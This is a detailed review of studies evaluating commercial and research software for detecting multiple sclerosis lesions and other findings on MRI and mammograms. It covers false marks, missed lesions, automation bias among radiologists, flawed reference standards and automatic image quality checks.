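Naga Karthik and colleagues also measured tissue bridges, the strips of intact cord beside the lesion, whose width helps predict recovery. In 15 patients, they found no significant difference between manual and automatic measurements. In one patient, however, the manual widths were 2.9 mm at the front and 3.0 mm at the back, while the automatic widths were 1.5 mm and 1.0 mm. A group comparison with so few patients can easily miss errors of this size.

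Some studies of cord injuries leave out the worst scans. *Predictive Value of Midsagittal Tissue Bridges on Functional Recovery*, for example, excluded images in which metal had made the quality or the view of the lesion inadequate. As a result, there is little evidence on implants, and these studies provide none on MS lesions next to metal. For injuries, researchers could at least get a first estimate from the Zürich data by comparing the scores of the 36 patients without hardware with those of the other 61.

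## How commercial tools perform in clinical follow-up

Most hospitals buy a finished lesion-detection program rather than train their own network. The developer has already chosen the training scans, the detection threshold and the rule for calling a lesion new. The developer's accuracy figures may not hold for another hospital's scanners and patients, so several groups have tested commercial programs on scans from routine care. Their results also bear on whether a radiologist still needs to read a scan when the program finds nothing new.

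### mdbrain in Denmark

*Prospective clinical evaluation of automatic lesion assessment in patients with multiple sclerosis* (Hindsholm, Langkilde and colleagues, 2025) tested mdbrain, the program that the Greifswald hospital uses. The study enrolled 112 MS patients who came for routine follow-up between September and December 2024. Their scans came from eight scanner models with varying protocols. Four neuroradiologists independently assessed each patient's current and earlier scans with and without the software.

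The researchers scored the program's own results for each patient against the radiologists' unaided readings. Precision ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. At the lower end, the radiologists found no new activity in about two-thirds of the patients the program flagged, and at the upper end, in about one-third.

The negative predictive value for new lesions was 0.89, meaning that about 11 of every 100 patients in whom mdbrain found no new lesions did have them according to the unaided reading. Hindsholm and colleagues consider the precision too low for research but think that the negative predictive value supports using the program to triage patients by urgency. In 2026, Hindsholm and colleagues reached a similar view of their own research model, which they think may help rule out new activity but can't reliably confirm it.

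Assessments with the mdbrain software were only 27 seconds shorter on average (p = 0.317). If the software made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one study in three.

Other studies found larger time savings. Health Imaging's *AI assistance helps rads shave 1/3 of their reporting times* describes an earlier test of mdbrain, in which four radiologists counted the lesions of 50 patients, first without the software and six weeks later with it. Reporting times fell by about a third. But the radiologists had already seen the patients once when they used the software. They also had to count every lesion, which is slow by hand and often skipped in routine reports. *Automated assessment of brain MRIs in multiple sclerosis patients* (Sieber, Rusche and colleagues, 2024) also reports a significant reduction in reading time. In the Danish study, the radiologists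 may have spent much of the time they saved on checking false marks.

Even so, the Danish radiologists found the program helpful in 87% of cases, particularly for counting lesions and finding small new ones, and reported difficulties in 11%. These ratings are hard to interpret because a reader can find a result helpful even when it is wrong. Henderson (2025), reporting from a meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 39 MS patients in which neuroradiologists reread some cases with AI results after 12 weeks. Readers who agreed with the AI were almost twice as likely to report a benefit, such as faster reading or more confidence. Most of those who disagreed reported none. A radiologist who accepts a false lesion also agrees with the software, so satisfaction can't rule out automation bias, the tendency to accept a wrong result that one would have rejected unaided.

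### Pixyl and Jazz in 35 patients

The French study by Mastilović and colleagues, which found 61 false new lesions, compared Pixyl.Neuro.MS and Jazz. Pixyl.Neuro.MS marks new lesions automatically, while Jazz aligns the two scans to help the radiologist find them. The radiologist can switch between the scans at the same spot with one click, which makes a new lesion seem to blink on and off. Jazz can also keep a chosen spot in view across scans.

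All 35 patients had both scans on the same 3-tesla scanner, typically about 16 months apart. They had come to the hospital for a second opinion or follow-up because of severe progression or many lesions, and about half had more than 20 lesions. A neuroradiologist with 15 years of experience (reader 1) and a trainee with four (reader 2) read the scans with Jazz, and six months later with Pixyl. Mastilović and colleagues compared these readings with the original hospital reports, which other radiologists had written.

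According to the reference standard, nine patients had new lesions and 26 did not. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Reading | Patients with new lesions found (of 9) | Stable patients cleared (of 26) | Flagged patients who had new lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine report | 2 | 26 | 2 of 2 |
| Reader 1 with Jazz | 8 | 26 | 8 of 8 |
| Reader 2 with Jazz | 7 | 26 | 7 of 7 |
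| Reader 1 with Pixyl | 9 | 26 | 9 of 9 |
| Reader 2 with Pixyl | 9 | 25 | 9 of 10 |
| Pixyl alone | 9 | 7 | 9 of 28 |

On its own, Pixyl correctly flagged all nine patients but also wrongly flagged 19 of the other 26. When the radiologists reviewed its marks, the only remaining false alarm was the trainee's. With Jazz, the readers raised no false alarms, but each missed one or two patients.

The 61 false marks, an average of 1.7 per patient, created a lot of work for the reviewers. About three in four red marks were wrong. Mastilović and colleagues attribute 39% of the false marks to artifacts, 28% to registration errors and 26% to slowly enlarging lesions. The artifacts typically lay where fluid meets air and bone, because a three-dimensional FLAIR scan can't fully suppress the signal there. Some registration errors occurred in patients with severe brain shrinkage, which changes the brain's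 shape.

Labeling a slowly enlarging lesion as new is a different kind of error, because the tissue really has changed. The enlargement probably reflects chronic inflammation at the lesion's edge. The distinction matters for treatment because Wattjes and colleagues don't yet recommend using slowly enlarging lesions to judge whether a drug is working in routine care.

Even if every artifact were removed, Pixyl would probably still have flagged more than half of the stable patients. If false marks fell on patients at random, an average of 61 ÷ 35 = 1.74 marks per patient would leave about 17% of patients (e^−1.74) with none. Without the 24 artifact marks, the average would be 37 ÷ 35 = 1.06, and about 35% would have none. The real marks were somewhat more clustered, since 7 of the 26 stable patients (27%) had none, so the 35% estimate may be too low.

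### How far to trust the Pixyl and Jazz figures

The study can't show that the software caused the improvement from two patients to nine, because the two readers never read the scans without it. The original reports came from other radiologists, who worked under time pressure and had to look for any abnormality, whereas the two readers worked in a quiet research setting and looked only for new lesions. The two readers might have found most of the nine patients with an ordinary viewer. When they used Pixyl, they had also already read the same cases with Jazz, six months earlier and in a different order.

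The same two readers, who could see both programs' output, also set the reference standard, so their accuracy was measured against their own judgments. The reference would lack any lesion that the programs and both readers had missed, so Pixyl's sensitivity of 100% means only that it flagged every patient in whom the readers eventually accepted a new lesion. Two authors work for the vendors, one of them as founder and chief executive of the company behind Jazz. According to the paper, authors without such ties did the analysis, and neither company had used the scans for development.

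Several published figures also disagree:

- The abstract puts the 21 new lesions in 19 patients and the text in nine. Only nine fits the published percentages, since the routine reports' sensitivity of 22.2% is 2 ÷ 9.
- The text says that reader 2 found new lesions in eight patients with Pixyl, but the paper's accuracy table gives a sensitivity of 100%, which would be nine.
- The paper counts 24 false marks from artifacts and 38 from other causes, which makes 62 instead of 61. The percentages for the three causes add up to about 94%.
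- The discussion blames registration for most of the false marks, although the results give artifacts the largest share.

These errors don't change the main finding, because Pixyl's unreviewed marks are unreliable under every version of the figures. The split by cause is approximate. Mastilović and colleagues note that newer releases of both programs aim to reduce false marks, so a hospital that buys Pixyl today may see fewer than 1.7 per patient.

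### What routine reports miss

The routine reports in that study missed seven of nine patients with new lesions. This figure is extreme and comes from a small group with unusually severe disease, but larger studies also show that routine reports miss many new lesions.

In *A real-world clinical validation for AI-based MRI monitoring in multiple sclerosis*, Barnett, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the program iQ-MS on 397 pairs of scans from 282 patients in Australia. They compared its results with the original radiology reports and with those of a core laboratory, where trained analysts measure scans for drug trials. When all three agreed, the researchers accepted the result as correct. When they differed, a neurologist and a neuroradiologist reviewed the images and all three results and decided together. By this standard, 60 pairs showed a new or enlarging lesion and 337 didn't. The counts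 below again follow from the published percentages.

| Method | Active pairs found (of 60) | Stable pairs wrongly flagged (of 337) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine report | 35 | 4 | 90% |
| Core laboratory | 51 | 12 | 81% |
| iQ-MS alone | 56 | 8 | 88% |

iQ-MS found 21 more active pairs than the reports did, at the cost of four more false alarms. Most of the difference came from enlarging lesions, which are harder to see than new ones. The reports missed an average of 0.16 enlarging and 0.07 new lesions per pair, while iQ-MS missed 0.02 of each. The definition of enlargement was generous, too. iQ-MS counts any new lesion voxels that touch an old lesion, whereas Danish radiologists require growth of more than 50%. Some of the changes that the reports "missed" might not have been worth reporting.

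A hospital with specialist neuroradiologists would gain less from iQ-MS, because their reports are more sensitive. On scans that specialists had read, the reports had a sensitivity of about 76%, compared with 58% overall, and iQ-MS had a sensitivity of about 91%.

These results are far better than Pixyl's. Based on the published averages, iQ-MS marked about 0.06 false new lesions per pair, compared with 1.7 for Pixyl. The number of old lesions doesn't obviously explain the difference, because patients in the iQ-MS study had 48 on average. A consistent scanning protocol doesn't seem to explain it either, because the scanner or its settings had changed in 79 of the 397 pairs. The figures imply that, among those 79, iQ-MS found all 12 active pairs and wrongly flagged two of the other 67.

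The reference standard may be part of the explanation. The study came from the tool's developers, and the two experts who settled disagreements knew which result came from which method. If they tended to favor the software, its measured sensitivity and precision would both rise. The core laboratory's analysts found only seven of the 12 active pairs with changed settings, which is a little suspicious, although people may simply find such pairs harder to compare. An independent neuroradiologist who didn't know the experts' decisions reviewed 20 of the 53 pairs in which the methods disagreed about activity, and agreed with the experts every time. However, this neuroradiologist could also see the three methods' output.

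### Physicians against a trial laboratory

A later comparison found an even larger gap between ordinary reading and computer-aided reading. *New/Enlarging T2 Lesions in a Progressive Multiple Sclerosis Trial Cohort* (the SPRINT-MS comparison) used 887 pairs of scans from 244 patients in SPRINT-MS, a drug trial that ran from 2013 to 2017. In the trial's analysis, software aligned the scans and marked new and enlarging lesions, and an expert then confirmed or corrected the marks. For the comparison, one neuroradiologist with more than ten years of experience read the original, unaligned images as in ordinary practice.

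The semi-automated method found new or enlarging lesions in 19.7% of pairs and the neuroradiologist in 5.2% (the abstract gives 5.7%, but the counts in the text fit 5.2%). Both found such lesions in 37 pairs, only the neuroradiologist in nine, and only the semi-automated method in about 139. Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Small lesions explain only part of this. When the researchers ignored lesions below 14 mm³, the volume of a sphere 3 mm across, the semi-automated method still found activity in 17.5% of pairs. With a limit of 50 mm³, it found activity in 13.9%. A second neuroradiologist reviewed seven pairs with large disagreements, this time using aligned and subtracted images, and found about as many lesions as the semi-automated method. The first neuroradiologist had found none in three of these pairs. The second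 reader knew both earlier results, so the check is weak, but its result is consistent with those for Jazz. Good alignment may provide much of the benefit of lesion software even if the program marks nothing, which would also keep it from marking artifacts as lesions.

The trial laboratory had rejected scans with excessive movement before the comparison, and an expert had removed false marks from the software's results. The study therefore shows how much an unaided reader can miss on acceptable scans, but provides no evidence about how the software alone would perform on poor ones. A hospital can't always reject a poor scan, and may have to call the patient back or use the images it has. The comparison also had only one ordinary reader and no independent reference standard. Its patients had progressive MS, in which new lesions are less common than in the relapsing form.

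Still, mdbrain's true precision may be higher than the 0.35 to 0.65 reported in Denmark, where unaided reading served as the reference. If the neuroradiologist's reading were the reference in the present study, the trial method would be right in only 37 of about 176 flagged pairs, a precision of 21%, even though an expert had already checked its marks. Some of the patients whom mdbrain flagged "falsely" may likewise have had real lesions that the unaided reader overlooked. The Danish radiologists did say that the program helped them find small new lesions. Without a better reference, nobody can tell how much higher its precision might be.

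### Clearing scans without a radiologist

Since most follow-up scans show nothing new, a hospital could save a lot of work if radiologists read only the scans the software flags. How safe this would be depends on how many of the cleared patients have new lesions. The table compares the programs with the radiologists on this point. In the iQ-MS and SPRINT-MS rows, "active" includes enlarging lesions.

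| Who or what cleared the scans | Reference | Scans cleared | Active scans among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reports, iQ-MS study | Expert consensus | 358 of 397 | 25 (7.0%) |
| iQ-MS alone | Expert consensus | 333 of 397 | 4 (1.2%) |
| Routine reports, Pixyl study | The two readers' consensus | 33 of 35 | 7 (21%) |
| Pixyl alone | The two readers' consensus | 7 of 35 | 0 |
| mdbrain alone | Unaided neuroradiologists | – | about 11% |
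| SPRINT-MS method, with expert correction | One unaided neuroradiologist | 711 of 887 | 9 (1.3%) |

The argument for letting software clear scans is that radiologists already clear many active ones by mistake. In the iQ-MS study, radiologists cleared 25 active scan pairs in their routine reports, while the software cleared four. An unreported new lesion is just as bad for the patient whether a radiologist or the software missed it. If the iQ-MS figures held everywhere, a hospital could leave 84% of its follow-up scans to the software and miss fewer lesions than it does now, provided that radiologists accepted most of the real lesions the software flagged.

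The figures for the other programs don't support this. A negative predictive value depends heavily on how many patients have new lesions, so mdbrain's 0.89 is compatible with very different sensitivities. Suppose a program with that value checks 100 patients with a precision of 0.5, near the middle of the Danish range. If it flags 10 patients, five of them have new lesions, as do about 10 of the 90 it clears, so it finds only a third of the 15 affected patients. Clearing all 100 without looking would have been right 85% of the time, hardly worse than the program's 89%. If the program instead flags 40 patients with the same precision and negative predictive value, 20 of them have new lesions and it misses about seven others, so it finds roughly three-quarters of those affected. A hospital that wants to skip review therefore needs to know the sensitivity as well.

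Pixyl made no mistakes among the patients it cleared, but it cleared only seven. Even if its true error rate for cleared patients were 35%, it would still get all seven right about one time in twenty. It also flagged 80% of all patients, so radiologists would still have had to read most of the scans.

If an artifact produces a false lesion, the scan goes to a radiologist, who can look at the spot and reject it. But when signal loss or blurring hides a real lesion, the program may clear the scan, and then nobody opens it. Neither Barnett and colleagues nor the SPRINT-MS comparison breaks down missed lesions by image quality, so the risk of missing a lesion in a poor scan could be well above the average.

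Radiologists also reported incidental findings in 42 of the 397 follow-up scans in the iQ-MS study, including eight meningiomas (tumours of the brain's lining), four strokes and an aneurysm. iQ-MS measures MS lesions and brain volume and isn't designed to detect any of these. If the findings were spread evenly, about 35 would be on the 333 scans that the program cleared, compared with four cases of MS activity that it missed. Many incidental findings are harmless or already known from earlier scans, but someone has to recognise the others. Barnett and colleagues write that radiologist oversight "remains paramount". Pixyl's vendor, Gleamer, doesn't propose to replace the radiologist either, and presents the program as a second reader on its *Pixyl.Neuro.MS* page.

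A more cautious option is to use the software only to set the order of reading. Radiologists would read flagged scans first and the others later, so a lesion the software missed would be found some days late rather than at the next scan a year later. This works only if the program flags a fairly small group. iQ-MS flagged 64 of 397 pairs, 56 of them correctly, which would make a useful priority list, but Pixyl's list would have contained 28 of 35 patients.

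A hospital that wanted to stop reading cleared scans would need a much larger test than most of these. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cleared patients have new lesions, it would have to check about 300 cleared patients and find no new lesions. The Danish study had 112 patients in total, and at the error rate it found, about 33 of 300 cleared patients would have new lesions.

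## Whether radiologists catch the software's errors

The software's errors do little harm if the radiologist rejects false lesions and finds missed ones. To measure how often radiologists catch these errors, researchers need to know what the same radiologist would have reported without the software. Comparing one radiologist using the software with another working without it would mix the software's effect with differences in skill. In a crossed reader study, every reader reads every scan twice, once with the software and once without. The two readings are weeks apart so that readers forget the cases, and their order is random because practice would otherwise favour whichever version came second.

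In the study by Mastilović and colleagues, readers rejected nearly all of Pixyl's false alarms. They never read scans without software, so the study doesn't compare reading with and without it.

### The French spinal cord trial

Lodé, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a deep learning segmentation tool to help detect spinal cord*, ran a crossed study of a program that marks MS lesions in the cord. The program is a U-Net that takes in the T2 and STIR scans together, which radiologists compare by eye to rule out artifacts. Lodé and colleagues trained it on 140 examinations from 40 scanners, then tuned it to find as many lesions as possible, even if it made more false marks. They assumed that readers would remove the false marks, so the study directly tests human review.

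The 20 readers were eight neuroradiologists, five general radiologists and seven neurologists with experience of MS. Each read the upper and lower cord scans of 50 patients and clicked on every lesion they saw. The two sessions were at least 15 days apart. The reference standard contained 206 lesions.

| Measure | Readers without the program | Readers with the program | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
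| Sensitivity, averaged over scans | 74.3% | 79.2% | 88.6% |
| Precision, averaged over scans | 69.0% | 70.1% | 54.4% |
| Real lesions found (of 206) | 145 | 152 | 175 |
| False lesions reported | 74 | 75 | 103 |
| Median reading time per scan | 58.1 s | 64.9 s | – |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the change in precision was not. Readers who saw the program's 103 false marks reported only one more false lesion than they had without the program. They must have rejected at least 28 of those marks, and probably many more, since some of the 75 false lesions they reported would have been their own. The totals don't show exactly how many they accepted, because a reader may accept a false mark from the program and drop one of their own.

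Readers also failed to accept many correct marks. Working alone, the average reader found 30 fewer real lesions than the program did. With the program's marks on the screen, the average reader found only seven more than when working alone, and so still left out at least 23 real lesions that the program had found.

Part of the reason is that the program's small marks were unreliable. Its marks smaller than 100 mm³ (the volume of a sphere 5.8 mm across) were correct 51% of the time, compared with 95% for larger marks. A reader who can't decide about a small mark therefore has about even odds of being wrong, whether they accept or reject it.

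Readers with under ten years' experience did no worse with the program, and they were the only group whose precision improved significantly, from 69.3% to 72.0%. Neuroradiologists found the largest share of lesions, 82.5% without the program and 86.2% with it.

Lodé and colleagues sorted the scans into the groups that matter for diagnosis: no lesions, one or two, and three or more. Readers put about as many scans in the right group with the program as without it. They took seven seconds longer per scan with the program, probably because they switched the mask on and off to check the marks. None of them had used the program before, so they might get faster.

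Lodé and colleagues selected 55 patients but excluded five because of poor image quality, presumably those with the worst artifacts. An artifact that causes the program to mark a false lesion can also make the image too poor for a reader to confirm that nothing is there. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well review works on the scans where it is most needed.

### Which false marks mislead readers

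In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested JLK-DWI, a commercial program that marks recent strokes on diffusion scans. One author works for the vendor. The program marked a false stroke in 175 of 363 patients whose symptoms had passed without leaving a visible lesion.

Two neuroradiologists sorted the 321 false marks by cause. Half came from magnetic susceptibility, with 128 caused by normal anatomy, often where the brain meets the skull, and 33 by diseased tissue such as microbleeds. Another 109 marked normal tissue that looks bright, and 48 marked older damage. They could not explain the other three. False strokes near bone and air are therefore common, as the physics of diffusion scans would suggest.

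Five readers, four of them residents, read scans from 250 patients with and without the program. Jeong and colleagues chose many of the 170 strokes because they were small or very recent. With the program, the readers' sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, while their specificity fell from 88.8% to 84.0%. The program's specificity on these scans was 50%, so the readers rejected most of its false alarms. In the 42 patients with false marks, they reported a stroke in about 15% of readings, ranging from 9.5% for two readers to 26.2% for another.

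The artifacts at the edge of the brain rarely misled readers. Jeong and colleagues identified 19 false marks that led a reader to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Seven were in the internal capsule, a bundle of nerve fibres deep in the brain where healthy tissue can look bright, and four were in the pons. Small strokes often occur in both places, so a mark there is believable. The readers could also check the diffusion map, where a real stroke is normally dark, while the program used only the diffusion scan itself.

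The same pattern probably holds in MS. A radiologist should find it easy to dismiss a bright patch next to the sinuses, but an artifact from flowing fluid beside a ventricle should be harder to dismiss because MS lesions form there. Jeong and colleagues also excluded poor-quality scans and did not select any cases for severe artifacts, so their readers saw artifacts mainly on otherwise acceptable images.

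The study's readers weren't told the patients' symptoms, which radiologists normally know and which were available to those who wrote the original hospital reports. On the same 250 patients, those reports had a specificity of 96.9%, far above that of the study's readers with or without the program, but a sensitivity of only 80.1%. Knowing the symptoms may help a radiologist reject a false mark, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists who wrote the reports were also more experienced than most of the study's readers.

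### Wrong results shown on purpose

Other researchers have chosen the software's errors in advance to measure automation bias. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did this with mdbrain, which can also look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall that may burst). Nine radiologists read MRI scans of the brain's arteries from 20 patients, with and without the program. In half of the patients, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in an artery, as an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues first showed the readers five correct results to build trust, and told them to look at the program's marks before the plain images.

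The three least experienced readers, residents with up to a year in neuroradiology, rated 19 of 30 harmless spots as certainly normal when they read without the program, but only seven when the program had marked the same spots. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. But they gained the most from the program too, with their sensitivity for real aneurysms rising from 69% to 100%. The three certified neuroradiologists rated 19 of the 30 spots as certainly normal both with and without the program.

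Two mammography experiments suggest that experience offers less protection than this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had shifted 30% of the software's ratings by one category, making them wrong but believable.

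| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms, 2025 | Harmless spots rated certainly normal, without and with a false mark | 63%, 23% | 60%, 47% | 63%, 63% |
| Mammograms, 2023 | Correct ratings, with right and wrong suggestions | 80%, 20% | 81%, 25% | 82%, 46% |
| Mammograms, 2026 | Wrong suggestions followed when the software came first | 42% | – | 30% |

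The drops in the 2023 study are large partly because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so some of the difference is the loss of correct help. Mammogram ratings are also less clear-cut than most aneurysms, because neighbouring categories differ only in the degree of suspicion. Still, very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The aneurysm experiment had only three neuroradiologists and ten false findings, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

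All three experiments used error rates that differ from those in everyday practice. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of people have an aneurysm, only about one in nine marks from a typical program shows a real one. Radiologists who see that many false marks every day would probably trust the program less than the study's readers did after five correct examples. They might then also reject more of the correct marks, as the French readers did with cord lesions.

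A radiologist may also act on a mark without believing it, an effect that would be missed by measuring only what readers believe. Two readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to recommend a follow-up for legal reasons even if they doubted the finding. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive software result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

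### Lesions that the software misses

When the software misses a lesion, the radiologist has no mark to check. Many of the readers in the aneurysm study assumed that the vendor had tuned the program for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might have missed. Kim and colleagues did not test whether this led the readers to overlook aneurysms.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error in mammography, using eye tracking. In *Automation bias in action*, ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial program. The set included 14 cancers that the program had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the program. They also fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

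On 14 healthy cases with false marks, by contrast, specificity rose from 21% without the marks to 39% with them. Each mark had a suspicion score beside it, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with scores of only 35% and 10%, where the number of readers who reported something suspicious fell from six to two.

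But all the readers worked without the program first. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose in the second session, which would also have happened if the readers had become more reluctant to call anything suspicious by then. Their sensitivity for the 26 cancers that the program found could settle the question, because a general reluctance would have lowered that too.

Taib and colleagues advise vendors to reduce missed cancers first, since readers can dismiss false marks. Lodé and colleagues made the same choice for the spinal cord. This approach has a limit because reading time rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more, and a patient with MS can have dozens.

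The mammogram results may not apply to MRI, and the MRI studies above provide little evidence on this point. JLK-DWI missed only about ten of the 170 strokes in the reader study, too few for a reliable comparison. The French trial allows a better comparison, because its program missed about 31 of the 206 cord lesions and 20 readers looked for each lesion with and without the program. If fewer readers found the missed lesions when using the program, its failure to mark them would be the likely cause.

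### Reading first without the software

In the Milan experiment, having radiologists form their own opinion before seeing the software's result helped little, if at all. When the software's rating came first, readers followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they read first, they changed a correct rating to match wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Reading first clearly didn't solve the problem, though the study was too small to rule out a benefit of, say, ten percentage points.

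Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, found something similar in people with no medical training. They asked 51 secondary-school students to diagnose arthritis on knee X-rays, first on their own and then with a program's answers. On the 27 images that a panel of radiologists considered clear, the students corrected 61 wrong answers and abandoned 40 right ones after seeing the program's answers. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), residents and less experienced radiologists also tended to change their initial assessments after seeing the software's result.

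Heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of the image influenced the software's output, worked better in the Milan experiment. With them, the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice fell to 17.8% when the software gave its assessment first and 17.2% when the radiologist did. However, the radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last of three sessions, after reading the same mammograms twice, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

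It is also unclear whether heatmaps would help with MS lesions. A mammogram rating applies to the whole breast, so a heatmap shows the reader where to look, but a lesion mask already does this. If the program has marked a ghost artifact beside a ventricle, a heatmap would probably highlight the same bright spot without helping the reader decide whether it is a lesion. A map of the program's uncertainty would provide different information.

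Reading first also leaves a record of what the radiologist saw unaided, an advantage these experiments don't measure. A hospital can compare that record with the final report to find out how often the software leads radiologists to change a correct answer to a wrong one. But a full unaided reading of every MS scan would use up much of the time the software is meant to save.

### Experts who disagree

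All these results depend on a reference standard for deciding which marks are false. In the French trial, two experts independently marked lesions using axial slices and a scan from another date, neither of which the 20 readers had. They agreed on 170 lesions and disagreed on 46. After discussion with a third expert, they upheld 36 of the 46, for a total of 206.

Each of the 36 was a lesion that one of the two experts had overlooked or rejected. On average, each expert had originally left out 18 of the 206 lesions, or 9%, despite having extra images. A reader with fewer images would be unlikely to find every lesion. Some of the "false" lesions the readers reported may also be real ones that both experts missed.

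Lodé and colleagues checked for this by pooling everything the 20 readers had clicked on and having the original two experts review it to add any lesions they had missed. Against this revised reference, sensitivity was 69.9% without the program and 74.5% with it, each more than four percentage points lower than before. The gain from the program was almost unchanged, so the comparison between reading with and without it is more reliable than either figure alone.

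Readers normally disagree about MS lesions, but how much depends on the question. *Does Interrater Variation Influence the Classification According to the Diagnostic Criteria* (2026) measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several readers. Agreement was high, at 0.84, on whether the cord contained any lesion. It fell to 0.56 for the region of the brainstem and cerebellum, and to about 0.3 when readers had to count lesions next to the ventricles or the cortex. Software that reports an exact lesion count is therefore scored on a question where experts often disagree.

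Expert references can also miss many lesions. Petrova, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation at 7 Tesla*, trained two networks, nnU-Net and DeepMedic, and tested them on 20 scans from 11 patients. For the reference, three doctors outlined the lesions, a senior radiologist and a neurologist corrected the outlines, and two people checked the test scans again. Three experts then re-examined the networks' false positives, the marks that matched no lesion in the reference. They judged 63% of nnU-Net's and 60% of DeepMedic's to be real lesions. Most of the others were blood vessels or lay in the cortex, brainstem or cerebellum.

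This raises the precision figures considerably. nnU-Net had an average precision of 0.84, so about 16 of every 100 marks counted as false. If 63% of those are real, about ten more marks are correct and the precision becomes 0.94. On the same assumption, DeepMedic's precision rises from 0.64 to about 0.86, so the share of its marks that are wrong may be about one in seven rather than more than a third.

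The re-examination was itself open to automation bias, because the experts were reviewing marks made by software. Petrova and colleagues don't mention mixing in randomly chosen spots that no program had marked, which would have shown how readily the experts accepted a spot as a lesion. They also re-examined only the apparent false marks. Some lesions in the original reference may have been artifacts or vessels, and removing those would have lowered the precision again.

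*A comparative study of deep learning for cortical lesion MRI segmentation*, also from 2026, shows how much such judgments can vary. Two experts reviewed the false marks made by programs designed to find MS lesions in the cortex. In patients with MS, one expert judged 95% of the marks to be MS lesions and the other 88%. Many were real white-matter lesions, which counted as errors because the programs were supposed to mark only lesions in the cortex. In patients with other diseases that resemble MS, one expert judged 15 of 18 false marks to be lesions and the other six. The study attributes the gap partly to the experts' different experience with those diseases. Re-examination may therefore be least reliable where a false lesion could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

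A faulty reference can change whether software appears to help. When Baltay and colleagues scored the students against the labels of the public X-ray collection, the program raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a significant improvement. On the 27 images that the radiologist panel considered clear, accuracy by the panel's standard rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 images that the panel considered borderline. The program had been trained on the collection's labels, so its output moved students' answers towards them and raised their scores. The panel's members often disagreed with each other, so their standard isn't necessarily better.

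The same problem affects the evidence that radiologists reliably catch the software's errors. When a reader rejects a mark that is false according to the reference, the study counts this as a caught error, even if the mark was a real lesion that the experts had missed. The revised reference in the French trial could correct this only for lesions that at least one reader had clicked on. If the program marked a real lesion and all 20 readers rejected it, the trial would still count the mark as the program's error and the rejection as the readers' success.

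A later scan can settle some of these cases. Movement and flow artifacts rarely return in exactly the same place, while a real MS lesion usually remains visible. Jeong and colleagues used this principle for stroke by having their panel compare each scan with another taken within seven days. A later scan helps less with metal, which can produce the same false lesion every time.

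## Whether software can flag its own bad results

A radiologist who checks every mask with equal care spends most of that time on masks that need no correction. The main alternative is automatic quality control, in which software grades each result and people focus on those with poor grades. This is safer than clearing every scan in which the program found no new lesions, since a scan with nothing marked can still get a poor grade.

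Quality control can include an input check, which measures whether the scan is good enough to analyse, and an output check, which estimates whether the finished mask is right. Neither check can replace the other, because software can produce a good mask from a blurred scan or a bad one from a sharp scan.

### Checking the image

Nithianandam, Kaur and Sao (2026), in *Interpretable Motion Artificat Detection in Structural Brain MRI*, describe a simple motion detector for T1 scans. After removing the skull, it measures the gradient at each point, meaning how steeply the brightness changes there. It then counts how many points have very faint gradients, slightly stronger ones and so on. In a sharp scan, most points lie inside uniform tissue, so the first group is large and the counts fall quickly. Movement blurs real edges and adds weak false ones to smooth tissue, which evens out the counts.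 The detector summarises the first five groups as

D = [(h₂ − h₁) + (h₃ − h₂) + (h₄ − h₃) + (h₅ − h₄)] ÷ h₁

where h₁ is the number of points in the faintest group, h₂ the number in the next, and so on. Most of the terms cancel, leaving D = h₅ ÷ h₁ − 1. If the first group has 100,000 points and the fifth has 20,000, D is −0.8. If movement changes these counts to 80,000 and 40,000, D rises to −0.5.

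The detector uses this number, D, in two ways. It averages D over 27 large overlapping blocks of the brain and compares the result with a threshold. It also calculates D for single slices in three directions and feeds the values to a tiny neural network, which produces 60 votes on the scan. A scan passes only if both methods accept it.

On MR-ART, the set of scans of volunteers nodding, the detector classified 94% of scans correctly. On scans from sites it had not seen in training, it classified 89% correctly, and every error was a good scan that it rejected. Half of the test scans were good, so it must have rejected about 22% of the good ones. At that rate, in a hospital where 10 of every 100 scans are poor, it would flag those 10 and about 20 good ones.

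Some of these rejections come from strict labels, because a scan from the unseen sites counted as good only if all three raters agreed. Noise too faint to see can also change the detector's result. Nithianandam and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a strength, but a hospital might not if it had to repeat or review scans that were adequate for finding lesions.

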